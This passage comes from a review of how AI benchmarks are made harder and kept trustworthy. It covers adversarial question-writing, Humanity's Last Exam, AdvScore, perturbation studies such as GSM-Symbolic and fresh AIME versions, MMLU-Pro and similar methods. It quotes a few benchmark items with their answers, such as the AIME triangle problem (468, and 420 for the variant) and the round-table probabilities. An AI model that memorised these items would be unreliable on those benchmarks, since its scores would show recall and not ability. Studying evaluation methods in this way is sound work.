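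The platform kept growing for a while. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a service that ran submitted models in the cloud and also measured their speed, memory use and robustness, and *Dynatask* (2022) made it easier to set up new tasks. The platform also hosted a fourth round of Adversarial NLI and a second round of AdversarialQA. At that point, RoBERTa-era models still scored about 50% on the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, and GPT-3, given only a few examples, scored barely above chance. But the open-ended series of rounds did not replace the fixed test, and when researchers next wrote questions against models on a large scale, they held a single round and published the result.

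### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is an extreme case of what Kiela and colleagues predicted about experts. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected its questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, at more than 500 institutions. The public set has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. About three-quarters require a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple-choice. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

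Before submitting a question, the contributor had to test it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review.

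Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields first scored each question and sent its author suggestions. In a second round, the organisers and the best of these reviewers chose the final set. Phan and colleagues recognised that a question can defeat a model without testing advanced knowledge, so they instructed second-round reviewers to give low marks to basic questions that models missed and to questions that were hard only because they needed a calculator.

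Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also be a co-author of the paper. These rewards attracted people whom a crowd worker's wage would not, and the prizes rewarded quality rather than quantity. But a question could earn nothing unless the models failed it, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. A question with an honest mistake in its key was therefore more likely to get past the models than a sound question.

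Reviewers were responsible for catching such mistakes, but the organisers did not expect them to verify a solution if this would take more than five minutes. This was a weaker check than Adversarial NLI's, which required other people to arrive at the same label themselves. The organisers later recruited students to solve samples in full and invited the public to report errors. They estimate that experts dispute about 15% of the published answers.

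At release, the models scored as follows. The last two models could not process images, so their scores cover only the text questions.

| Model | On the screening panel | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5 |
| o3-mini (high) | No | 13.4 |

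The panel models scored above zero because their answers vary from one attempt to the next and because of the allowance for multiple-choice questions. Phan and colleagues point out that the scores are low partly by design, and warn that small differences this close to zero are weak evidence of progress. Grok 2's score is more informative, because it got only 3.0% even though no contributor had written questions against it.

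Scores rose quickly. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. In 2026, Akhtar and colleagues reported a gap between leading models that, together with their saturation index, fits a best score of about 38%. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, now lists the full exam among the "legacy" evaluations on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, alongside MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro. The firm's current index uses HLE-Diamond, a version with 1,000 questions. The exam's organisers have announced HLE-Rolling, a version with regular corrections and new questions, which brings back part of the idea behind Dynabench.

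### Can people still answer what models cannot?

Dynabench asked for examples that fool a model but not another person. This condition can lapse, because models improve after the questions are written. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed AdvScore to measure whether it still holds. It starts from item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the same table of answers. The probability of a correct answer is

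p = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ × (skill − difficulty)))

Here γ, the item's discrimination, measures how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. An ambiguous question tends to have a low γ, because skilled people do only slightly better on it than less skilled people.

The researchers fit this formula to the answers of people and models together. They then take the people with above-average skill and the models with above-average skill, and compute the probability that a typical member of each group answers the item correctly. The margin, μ, is the first probability minus the second. Two adjustments follow:

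AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

The first adjustment, δ, measures how much the success probabilities of the most skilled people differ, and lowers the score of items that may be ambiguous. The second, κ, gives higher scores to items that separate strong from weak test-takers. Sung and colleagues define it with an integral that, for positive γ, simplifies to κ = 1 − exp(−γ).

Suppose skilled people have an 80% chance of answering an item correctly and skilled models have a 50% chance, with δ = 0.1 and γ = 2. The margin is 0.30, κ is about 0.86, and the AdvScore is 0.30 / 1.1 × 1.86, or about 0.51. If the two groups' chances were swapped, the score would be about −0.51. If an item's answer key is wrong and nobody matches it, the margin is near zero, so the item contributes almost nothing, whereas a failure screen would count it as a success. AdvScore protects less well against ambiguity,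 because δ cannot exceed 0.5 and so even the most disputed item loses only a third of its score.

A dataset's AdvScore is the average over its items. Sung and colleagues compared four datasets, using models released between 2020 and 2024:

| Dataset | Content | AdvScore in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | Trivia written against models in 2023 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | Quiz questions written against models | 0.13 |
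| FM2 | True-or-false claims from a fact-checking game | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | Questions that combine two facts | −0.21 |

TrickMe had the highest score of the older sets in 2020, but its score then fell sharply. Scores for FM2 and Bamboogle have been negative since 2022, meaning that skilled models were by then more likely than skilled people to answer their questions correctly. The comparison did not include Adversarial NLI or AdversarialQA.

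AdvQA, the researchers' own dataset, held up best. They had found that crowd workers often wrote ambiguous questions, so they recruited trivia writers. After editing and a tournament, they kept 182 of 399 questions. To answer one of them, you have to recognise that Barnard and Smith are among the Seven Sisters colleges, then subtract four to get the play *Three Sisters*. The comparison somewhat favours AdvQA because some of its human answers came from teams of three or four trivia experts, whereas Bamboogle's came from crowd workers. When asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one of these workers replied "No idea", while GPT-4 named James Cameron. A negative AdvScore can therefore reflect what the chosen people don't know as well as what models have learned.

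Humanity's Last Exam would probably do badly on this measure with almost any ordinary group of people, because few of them could answer its questions either. It tests whether one model can match many specialists, each in their own field. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it is different from finding tasks that are easy for people and hard for models.

### General weaknesses or one model's quirks?

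The main argument for writing questions against a model is that people come up with questions that a filter could not find in an existing pool. There is good evidence that the questions become more varied. The longest run of words a question shares with its passage averages three words in SQuAD but two in questions written against RoBERTa, so models can rely less on matching phrases. Bartolo and colleagues also found more questions that require comparison, background knowledge or several steps. In Adversarial NLI, the writers changed tactics as the adversary improved. Numerical reasoning appeared in 38% of first-round pairs but fewer than 20% of third-round ones, while pairs that depend on word meanings became about twice as common.

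The main argument against writing questions to defeat a model is that some of the difficulty is specific to that model. Bartolo and colleagues tested this by retraining each adversary on the same data from a different random start. The original models had, by construction, matched none of the answers exactly. The retrained models matched 11.6% for BiDAF, 18.9% for BERT and 16.1% for RoBERTa. On ordinary SQuAD questions, such retrained models matched between 57% and 75%, so retraining removed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the drop.

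Much of the remaining difficulty was shared with other models. On the questions written against RoBERTa, a BERT trained on SQuAD matched only 17.3% of the answers, hardly better than a new copy of RoBERTa. But on the questions written against BERT, RoBERTa matched 31.3%, well above the new copies of BERT. Results on Adversarial NLI also depended on which model the writers were trying to defeat. After the same training, RoBERTa beat XLNet by 6.2 points on the round written against BERT, but trailed it by 1.8 and 3.9 points on the two rounds written against RoBERTa. The RoBERTa models originally used as adversaries in those two rounds scored below chance on them. Writers evidently found real weaknesses, and also some that mattered more for one family of models than for another.

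The usual remedy is to test questions against several different models. Nie and colleagues chose at random among copies of RoBERTa, which guards against the flaws of one copy but not against flaws that RoBERTa models share. Humanity's Last Exam used a broader panel of six models from three companies, although four were from OpenAI. A broader panel makes it less likely that a question exploits one model's quirk, but it doesn't help with wrong answer keys, which count against every model on the panel equally.

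Researchers have also used these questions as training data, with mixed results. Nie and colleagues found that replacing part of the ordinary data with adversarial pairs greatly improved RoBERTa's scores on adversarial tests and barely lowered its scores on ordinary ones. Bartolo and colleagues found that training RoBERTa only on questions written to defeat it lowered its word-overlap score on SQuAD from 82.8 to 72.1, but that adding SQuAD's own questions to the training data reversed almost all of the drop.

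## If a small change to a question lowers the score, what has been shown?

Benchmark builders can alter existing questions instead of looking for new ones. Researchers call a controlled change of this kind a perturbation. It allows a closer comparison than filtering questions or writing questions to defeat a model, because the same model answers two nearly identical questions. If the model gets the original right and the altered version wrong, it may have memorised the original, but the change may also have made the arithmetic harder or the question unclear.

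### What the change leaves alone

The mildest changes alter a question's wording but not its answer, for example by rephrasing it, renaming the people in it or adding an irrelevant detail. In one question from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The researchers added that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. This doesn't change the total, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

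Other changes replace the numbers and keep the method. A problem from the 2024 AIME asks for the product of two sides of a triangle. It gives the radius *R* of the circle through the triangle's corners, the radius *r* of the circle inside it, and a condition that makes the product equal to 6*Rr*. With radii of 13 and 6, the answer is 468. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the radii to 14 and 5, which makes the answer 420. A model that can derive the formula should solve both versions, while one that only remembers "468" will fail the new one.

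A small edit can also change the answer or the method. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a sample of items very close to an original test item, each with its own correct label. A model is consistent on the set only if it labels every item correctly. Suppose a test of positive and negative opinions contains the sentence "Nobody left the cinema disappointed", and the contrast set includes "Everybody left the cinema disappointed". A model that treats "disappointed" as a sign of a bad review gets only the second right.

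In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made edits like this to competition maths problems. In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are picked at random to give a presentation, and the task is to find the chance that they sit in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible groups do, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three present in a set order, and the first must sit beside the second and the second beside the third. Now 20 of 720 ordered choices qualify, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the altered version correctly in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten wrong answers, it treated the new condition as the old one and followed the original solution.

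### Rival explanations of a drop

A lower score after a change has at least four possible causes. The model may have been familiar with the original. Its reasoning may be brittle, so that it can solve a problem in one form but not in an equivalent one, even if it has seen neither before. The change may have made the question harder for anyone. Or the new question may be faulty, with a wrong label or an ambiguous text. Only familiarity means that the model's original score was inflated, and the last two causes aren't weaknesses of the model at all. Each needs its own control:

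| Explanation | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Change equally hard problems that models are unlikely to have seen | Scores fall only on the well-known problems |
| Brittle reasoning | Compare several equivalent versions, all new to the model | Results differ between versions by more than they do between repeated attempts at one version |
| Harder question | Test people on both versions, or match the size of the numbers and the number of steps | People also do worse, or the drop disappears after matching |
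| Faulty question | Have experts solve the new questions without seeing the key | The drop disappears once the flawed questions are gone |

The causes can also combine. Claude probably answered 1/12 to the round-table problem only because it was somewhat familiar with the original and also failed to notice what had changed. Before looking for any cause, researchers have to check that the drop is larger than chance would produce.

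### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The experiment that made such tests famous had few of these controls. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, then drew 50 versions of each to make 50 new tests of 100 questions. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Gemma2-9b-it, for example, fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, and Phi-2 fell from 53.0% to 41.4%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The strongest models' scores changed less. GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%, and o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that GSM8K questions had leaked into training data, and hypothesised that current language models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

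One problem was that the comparison depended on a single test of 100 original questions. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of them right, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%, which includes its 82.1% score on the new versions. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov tested each of the 25 models separately in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). Three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. Two of those four results are doubtful because the published table gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version the same GSM-Symbolic score, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8b also share a score, so these may be copying errors.

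Ivanova and colleagues also looked for a general decline across models. They used seven models from different families to avoid counting similar models several times, and found weak evidence of a decline (p = 0.047 with the largest model in each family, 0.078 with the smallest).

In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results were not significant under these assumptions but rejected the assumptions. They argued that anyone who truly understands a grade-school problem will solve it every time when only the names change, so it makes little sense to treat each answer as a weighted coin toss. Gemma2-9b did not meet that standard, which is reasonable evidence that it was unreliable. It is weaker evidence that the model could not reason, because a solver can understand a problem and still make a mistake while working through it.

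The new questions were also somewhat harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template is based on a question with a total of 62 toys, but it draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it could not have produced the original question. Ivanova and colleagues measured how well two models add numbers of different lengths, and estimated from this that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on this template by 4.5 points and Llama3-8b-instruct's by only 0.8.

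Arithmetic errors could explain about two points of Gemma2-9b-it's eight-point drop from GSM8K to GSM-Symbolic. Mirzadeh and colleagues, who thought that arithmetic mattered little, found that 98.9% of the model's calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If a problem takes four calculations, those rates imply that the model gets all four right 95.7% of the time on GSM8K and 93.4% on GSM-Symbolic.

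Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models with a better test, which accounts for the underlying problem shared by an original question and its 50 versions. Eight models' scores changed significantly when tested one at a time. The researchers confirmed that the new versions contained larger numbers overall, and when they allowed for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

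They then varied the worked examples in the prompt to find out why the eight models had trouble, and the reasons differed:

- **Phi-2** no longer showed a significant drop when it wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic. Its problem was probably calculation.
- **Gemma-2b** no longer showed one when the examples first listed the known quantities, which suggests that it had been losing track of them.
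- **Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral** were largely unaffected by larger numbers and did significantly worse only with the original prompt. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for this except patterns learned from training data.

All of these models are small and several generations old. Recent models do well when the numbers in grade-school problems change. The 16 models that Cheng and colleagues tested averaged 94.9% on the original GSM8K problems and 95.2% on new versions.

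### Were the irrelevant clauses irrelevant?

The statistical objections do not apply to the other main result in *GSM-Symbolic*. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses like the one about small kiwis, GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the drop from GSM8K was significant for all 25 models. Including eight solved versions of the same question without the clause in the prompt did not help some models, but it helped some weaker ones considerably.

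It is less clear that a sensible reader should ignore all such clauses. Apple did not release its questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a rerun with new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to write irrelevant clauses for 945 questions, and GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses to be irrelevant. It accepted a clause about unpaid leave in February in a question about a later month. It rejected one saying that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the total.

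On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost the same kind of drop as the models of 2024. On the 117 approved questions, they lost between zero and two points, and no loss was statistically distinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o tested was the version available when *GSM-Symbolic* came out, so better models can't be the only reason for the difference. Much of the original drop may have come from models using information that there was some reason to treat as relevant.

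The rerun does not settle the question, however. The judge was a language model, and it may have rejected fair clauses because they confuse models, which would remove questions that models tend to fail, the reverse of a failure screen. One rejected clause mentioned that the same bags held 8 kilograms last season, which most people would probably ignore. Claude, used as a second judge, kept more of the clauses (36%), but the drop disappeared on its selection too. A set of 117 questions is also too small to rule out a loss of a few points. The most useful control would be to give the clauses to people and see how many of them subtract the small kiwis, which neither study reports doing.

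### When the old method no longer works

Huang and colleagues started from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each, changing as little of the text as possible. The original method still solves one version but not the other, and both have different answers from the original. Another annotator checked each answer. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the 18 models:

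| Model | Original | Same method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

All 18 models did worse on the problems that needed a new method. But the annotators had deliberately made these problems harder, so the drop does not show by itself that the models were reusing the old method. To estimate how often this happened, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, by which they mean applying a remembered technique without checking that it still fits. These figures are rough, since eight errors out of 20 would be consistent with a true share from about 22% to 61%. They also found that showing a model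 the original problem and its solution could make it do worse on the new-method version, which greater difficulty alone would not explain.

MATH also has a built-in control for familiarity, because it is split into training problems, which developers may use freely, and test problems, which they are not supposed to train on. On the training problems, MetaMath-13B scored 32.3% on the originals and 7.3% on the same-method versions. On the test problems, it scored 5.2% on the originals and 7.8% on the new versions. The new versions were therefore not harder in general, and the model's advantage on the training problems came almost entirely from familiarity.

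The control gives a different result for o1-mini on the new-method problems, where the model lost 14.6 points on those from the training part and 17.4 on those from the test part. If familiarity with particular originals had caused the loss, we would expect a larger loss on the training part. But the test problems have been public for years, so o1-mini may have seen both parts.

### Fresh versions of AIME problems

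Cheng and colleagues built their experiment around controls of this kind. They chose four benchmarks that differ in how hard they are and how widely they have circulated, and had a language model, GPT-5, turn each original problem into three pieces:

1. **A question template**, with slots for the values that can change. For the triangle problem, the slots are the two radii.
2. **A generator**, a program that picks new values for the slots and keeps them within limits that make sense.
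3. **An answer program**, which checks the values and computes the label.

The answer program for the triangle follows from a short derivation. Let *O* be the centre of the outer circle and *I* the centre of the inner one. In the problem, the lines *IA* and *OI* are perpendicular.

OI² = R² − 2Rr

IA² = R² − OI² = 2Rr

AB × AC = IA² + 4Rr = 6Rr

The first line is a standard result, and the second applies Pythagoras to the right angle at *I*. Each new pair of radii then gives a new problem whose answer is computed, so GPT-5 never has to solve it. Cheng and colleagues also used the method to write harder problems, but the versions with new radii keep the original computation.

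Before accepting the three pieces, the researchers checked that the programs ran and that the answer program gave the known answer for the original values. A language model also checked the new questions for contradictions and ambiguities. If a check failed, GPT-5 could revise its work, up to 20 proposals per problem. This produced new versions of every GSM8K and AIME problem and of 89 of the 100 problems in Beyond-AIME, a harder and less widely used set. The other 11 Beyond-AIME problems stayed in the comparison as restatements of the originals. Preparing all 1,319 GSM8K problems cost about $100, while AIME problems cost about $11 each.

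Six auditors with PhD-level training then solved the AIME and Beyond-AIME questions without seeing the programs. They accepted all 220, of which 209 were new versions. The true error rate among the new versions is therefore probably below about 2%, so faulty questions are unlikely to explain a large drop in score. The GSM8K versions had only the automatic checks.

Sixteen models from nine families answered every question five times. The November 2026 version of the paper reports these average scores, in percent:

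| Benchmark | Hard for these models | Widely circulated | Original | Fresh | Change (points) | Models that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | No | Yes | 94.85 | 95.20 | +0.35 | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | Yes | Less | 58.34 | 57.30 | −1.04 | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | Yes | Yes, for a shorter time | 79.21 | 72.13 | −7.08 | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | Yes | Yes | 84.46 | 70.25 | −14.21 | 16 of 16 |

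### Why the controls point to familiarity

If the rewriting had garbled questions or produced wrong labels, the GSM8K scores should have fallen too, but they did not. GSM8K can't rule out much else, because its problems are easy enough for these models to solve without having seen them before. If new numbers made competition problems harder in general, or if models could not carry a difficult method over to new values, Beyond-AIME scores should have fallen about as much as AIME scores. They fell by one point, or about 1.2 if all of the loss came from the 89 problems with new versions. Scores fell clearly only on the problems that were both hard and widely circulated.

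The two AIME years also fit this explanation. The 2024 problems had been public for longer, and scores on them fell twice as far as on the 2025 problems, although the edits to both years were about the same size. GPT-5 wrote the new versions and was also one of the models tested, so the researchers repeated the comparison with versions written by other models. Scores fell by 12.8 points for 2024 and 6.9 for 2025 when Gemini 3 Pro wrote them, and by 15.1 and 6.3 when Claude Opus 4.6 did.

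Some of the drop could still come from added difficulty specific to AIME. As Bean and colleagues noted, AIME problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a program that picks new numbers may make it harder. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the size of an edit does not show how much harder it makes a problem. In one of their examples, Gemini 3 Pro solved a problem about colouring the corners of an octagon but failed the version with a 12-sided polygon. The original requires cases with up to four corners of one colour and the new version up to six, so the new version is more work for anyone. Another failure is harder to explain by added difficulty. DeepSeek V3.2 solved a problem about placing chips on a 5-by-5 grid, then failed the version with a 1-by-2 grid because it treated the grid as a 2-by-2 square.

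The results also rest on only 30 problems per year. The drop on AIME 2024 is equivalent to losing about four of the 30 problems, and the drop on AIME 2025 about two. A few originals whose new versions happen to be much harder could account for the difference between the years, and would affect all 16 models together. The paper's 95% interval for the 2024 drop, 11.4 to 17.0 points, does not cover this risk because it reflects variation among models, not among problems. The repeats with other authors make an unlucky set of new versions less likely, but they start from the same originals. Familiarity is still the best explanation of the whole pattern, though the size of its effect is uncertain.

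Cheng and colleagues concede that they inferred familiarity with the problems from how the models behave. Confirming that the problems were in the training data would require inspecting that data, which only the developers have. The researchers propose a further test that outsiders could run, comparing the effect of fresh versions on an older set of problems and on a set published after every model's training had ended. If they are right, fresh versions should lower scores only on the older set.

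### Which models fell furthest

Scores on AIME 2024 fell unevenly enough to change the order of the models. GLM-4.6 tied for fourth on the originals with 90.7% and came twelfth on the fresh versions with 71.7%. On AIME 2025 it went from first to seventh. The eight places it lost on AIME 2024 represent a small gap between models, because those ranked fourth to twelfth on the fresh versions were only 3.6 points apart.

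MiniMax M2 lost more points on AIME 2024, dropping from 84.7% to 55.7%, a loss twice the average. But it fell fewer places, from twelfth to fourteenth, because it had started near the bottom. It also had the largest drop on AIME 2025, at 19.7 points. On Beyond-AIME it lost just 2.4 points, so it does not seem to have unusual trouble with altered competition problems in general. On GSM8K, both GLM-4.6 and MiniMax M2 scored slightly higher on the fresh versions than on the originals.

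## How can a question be made harder without losing a reliable answer?

Changing the numbers in an AIME problem produces a new problem of roughly the same difficulty, but a saturated benchmark needs harder ones. Each new problem also needs a correct answer, and a problem that is too hard for the best models may also be too hard for the model or person who has to work out its answer. Benchmark builders therefore usually try to reuse an answer that somebody has already checked, or to have a program compute the new one.

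### More answer options

The cheapest change is to add wrong options to a multiple-choice question. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest among *m* options, its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k) / m

A model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses the rest at random scores 0.60 + 0.40 / 4 = 70% with four options and 0.60 + 0.40 / 10 = 64% with ten. Its score drops six points with no change in ability. A model that can answer 90% loses only 1.5 points, so extra options have the least effect on the scores of the leading models, which are the ones benchmark builders most want to tell apart.

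*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) raised the number of options in MMLU from four to ten, and scores fell by 16 to 33 points, far more than the loss of lucky guesses can explain. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, which under the formula means it answered about 85% of the questions correctly without guessing. Having fewer lucky guesses would have lowered its score only to about 86%, but it scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro.

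The rest of the drop came from other changes. Wang and colleagues ran eight small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions, 42% of the total, that more than four of the models answered correctly. This cut 60% of the business questions but only 16% of the maths questions. They added science and engineering problems from a website and two existing collections. They also used GPT-4-Turbo to write the six extra options, which were meant to be plausible, so a model that found answers by elimination had more options to rule out. They made all these changes together, so their results do not show how much each contributed.

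MMLU-Pro seems to require more reasoning than MMLU. GPT-4o's score improved by 1.5 points on MMLU and by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro when it wrote out its steps before answering. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo also grew, from 2.2 points on MMLU to 8.9 on MMLU-Pro.

Even this simple method put the labels at risk, because when a model writes six more wrong options, some of them turn out to be right. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged possible cases and human experts checked them. The experts found 1,953 such options among the questions from MMLU, about one for every four questions that had survived the filter. They removed them, which is one reason 17% of the questions have fewer than ten options. Few label errors seem to have remained, since experts who reviewed 120 of GPT-4o's wrong answers attributed only 2% of them to a wrong label.

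The extra room for improvement that MMLU-Pro created lasted about two years. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro without writing out any reasoning. One response is to add further plausible answer options, as *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) does in a variant called MMLU-Robust.

Eltahir and colleagues instead reuse existing options. They combine the options from several questions about the same text or topic into one list and ask the model to match each question to its answer. With five four-option questions, the list has 20 options, and the chance of guessing all five answers drops from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 1,860,480. On QuALITY, a test about long articles, the strongest model fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, while the small Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. On MMLU-Pro, the strongest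 model lost about one point. The weaker models had apparently relied more on eliminating bad options, so pooling exposes that reliance but adds little room to measure further progress by the strongest models.

The longer list of options lowered accuracy only when the wrong answers were plausible. On QuALITY, five smaller models averaged 75.8% on ordinary multiple choice and 59.6% with the normal pool, but 84.2% when the researchers filled the pool with correct answers to unrelated questions.

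Pooling needs no new labels, but it makes the existing ones less reliable, because QuALITY checked each answer only against its own question's three wrong options. For 7.5% of the questions, at least two of three screening models marked another option in the pool as also correct.

### Harder versions of the same task

Builders can also replace the questions with harder ones that test the same skill. BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 tasks from a collection of more than 200. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), its builders excluded tasks on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater. Models later saturated these tasks, and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) replaced each one with a much harder task that requires similar reasoning.

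At release, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best model specialised in reasoning scored 44.8%. These are harmonic means, which weak tasks pull down sharply, so the scores are lower than ordinary averages would be. For example, a model that gets 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%.

The replacement tasks are so hard that many small models score near chance, according to *ReSyn* (2026). One model of about seven billion parameters did worse than a rule that always gives the most common answer in each task. A harder test can therefore make differences between strong models measurable again but hide those between weak ones.

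Low scores on a harder task also don't show that it requires the same skill as the original. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, tried to make Korean exam questions harder while holding the required knowledge fixed. For each original question, GPT-5.5 listed the facts and rules that a solver needs. It then wrote new questions that used only this list but made the knowledge harder to apply. An easy question states how a rule fits the case, while the hardest ones require the solver to decide which of two or more competing rules governs. When the researchers left out the list, the share of new questions that needed outside knowledge rose from 1.9% to 20.4%.

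Reliable questions of this kind took a lot of work to produce. GPT-5.5 wrote 1,964 candidates, but only 294 passed both an eleven-point check by a language model and a failure screen with the smaller GPT-5-nano. Revisions brought the number to 623. People then reviewed 301 of these, accepting 252 as written and another 35 after corrections, for a total of 287 questions. The team ran short of time and money to check the rest, many of which may have been usable. However, reviewers found a fault in 16% of the candidates they checked, even though all of them had passed the automatic stage.

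### Changing the text but not the answer

Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *HARDEN*, avoid the need for a new label by rewriting only the input. Their system searches for a version of the text that a model finds harder but that still has the original answer:

1. **List the complications.** Claude Opus 4.8 studies the benchmark and proposes eight to eleven ways to complicate its texts. For financial reports, these include mixing number formats and adding figures that the question doesn't require.
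2. **Write variants.** Claude writes 11 versions of one text.
3. **Check them.** Separate calls to the same model vote on whether each version still contains the evidence for the original answer and whether it looks realistic. A program checks the format.
4. **Test them.** The model under test answers each surviving version ten times. The search discards any version that the model never gets right and keeps the five with the lowest scores.
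5. **Repeat.** The hardest version becomes the starting point for the next round, up to four rounds in all.

The rule in step 4 is the reverse of a failure screen. It removes some valid hard questions, but also many that have become impossible to answer.

In one example, the model must say whether a confidentiality agreement requires a party to destroy or return confidential information when the agreement ends. The correct answer is that the agreement doesn't mention this. The search added ceremonial clauses at the start, each beginning with "WHEREAS", and more formal wording around the signatures. These additions clearly don't change the correct answer, but the largest model tested went from ten correct answers out of ten to three. The drop therefore reflects a weakness of the model, not a faulty label.

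Kumaran and colleagues ran the search on 200 cases from each of three benchmarks, with three sizes of Qwen3.5. Accuracy fell by an average of 16.1% on financial reports, 36.3% on medical abstracts and 15.6% on contracts. Asking Claude for a single harder version, with the same checks, barely changed accuracy on the reports and contracts and slightly raised it on the abstracts. Some of the search's advantage may be luck, because it picks the lowest of up to 44 scores that each rest on only ten answers. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so they don't know whether it would help the models ignore the added material.

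It is less certain that the answers stayed correct in general. The researchers gave people 40 rewritten cases, 20 that the automatic check had accepted and 20 that it had rejected. The people accepted all of the first group and 19 of the second. Because they accepted nearly everything, their agreement with the check on the first group is weak evidence that the check is reliable. In a second study, the check matched the researchers' own labels on 86% of 21 pairs of financial texts. Kumaran and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and call for larger studies.

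### Working out the answer by logic

In *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026) derive the new label from the old one. Their method, LogiHard, turns the four options of a question into statements and asks which combinations of them hold. Suppose the earlier question about Mia's pencils had the options I (39), II (48), III (57) and IV (35). Since I is right and the others are wrong, the answers to the new options follow automatically:

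| New option | Correct? |
|---|---|
| Only I | Yes |
| I or III | Yes |
| Neither II nor IV | Yes |
| Only II | No |
| Not I | No |

The model has to select every correct option. A program can compute the new question's label from the original label, so nobody needs to solve the new question. Remembering that the answer used to be "A" doesn't help the model much.

Liu and colleagues transformed 539 questions from exams such as the LSAT and the Chinese civil service exam. Twelve models scored between 51.7% and 74.2% on difficult questions in the ordinary format, and between 5.0% and 38.3% on transformed questions. The two sets contain different questions, so the size of the drop is approximate. Thirty graduate-level volunteers answered the same 30 questions in both formats, and their accuracy fell only from 84.0% to 79.5%. The transformation also lowered accuracy outside logic exams, from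 89.84% to 42.86% on 128 MMLU questions.

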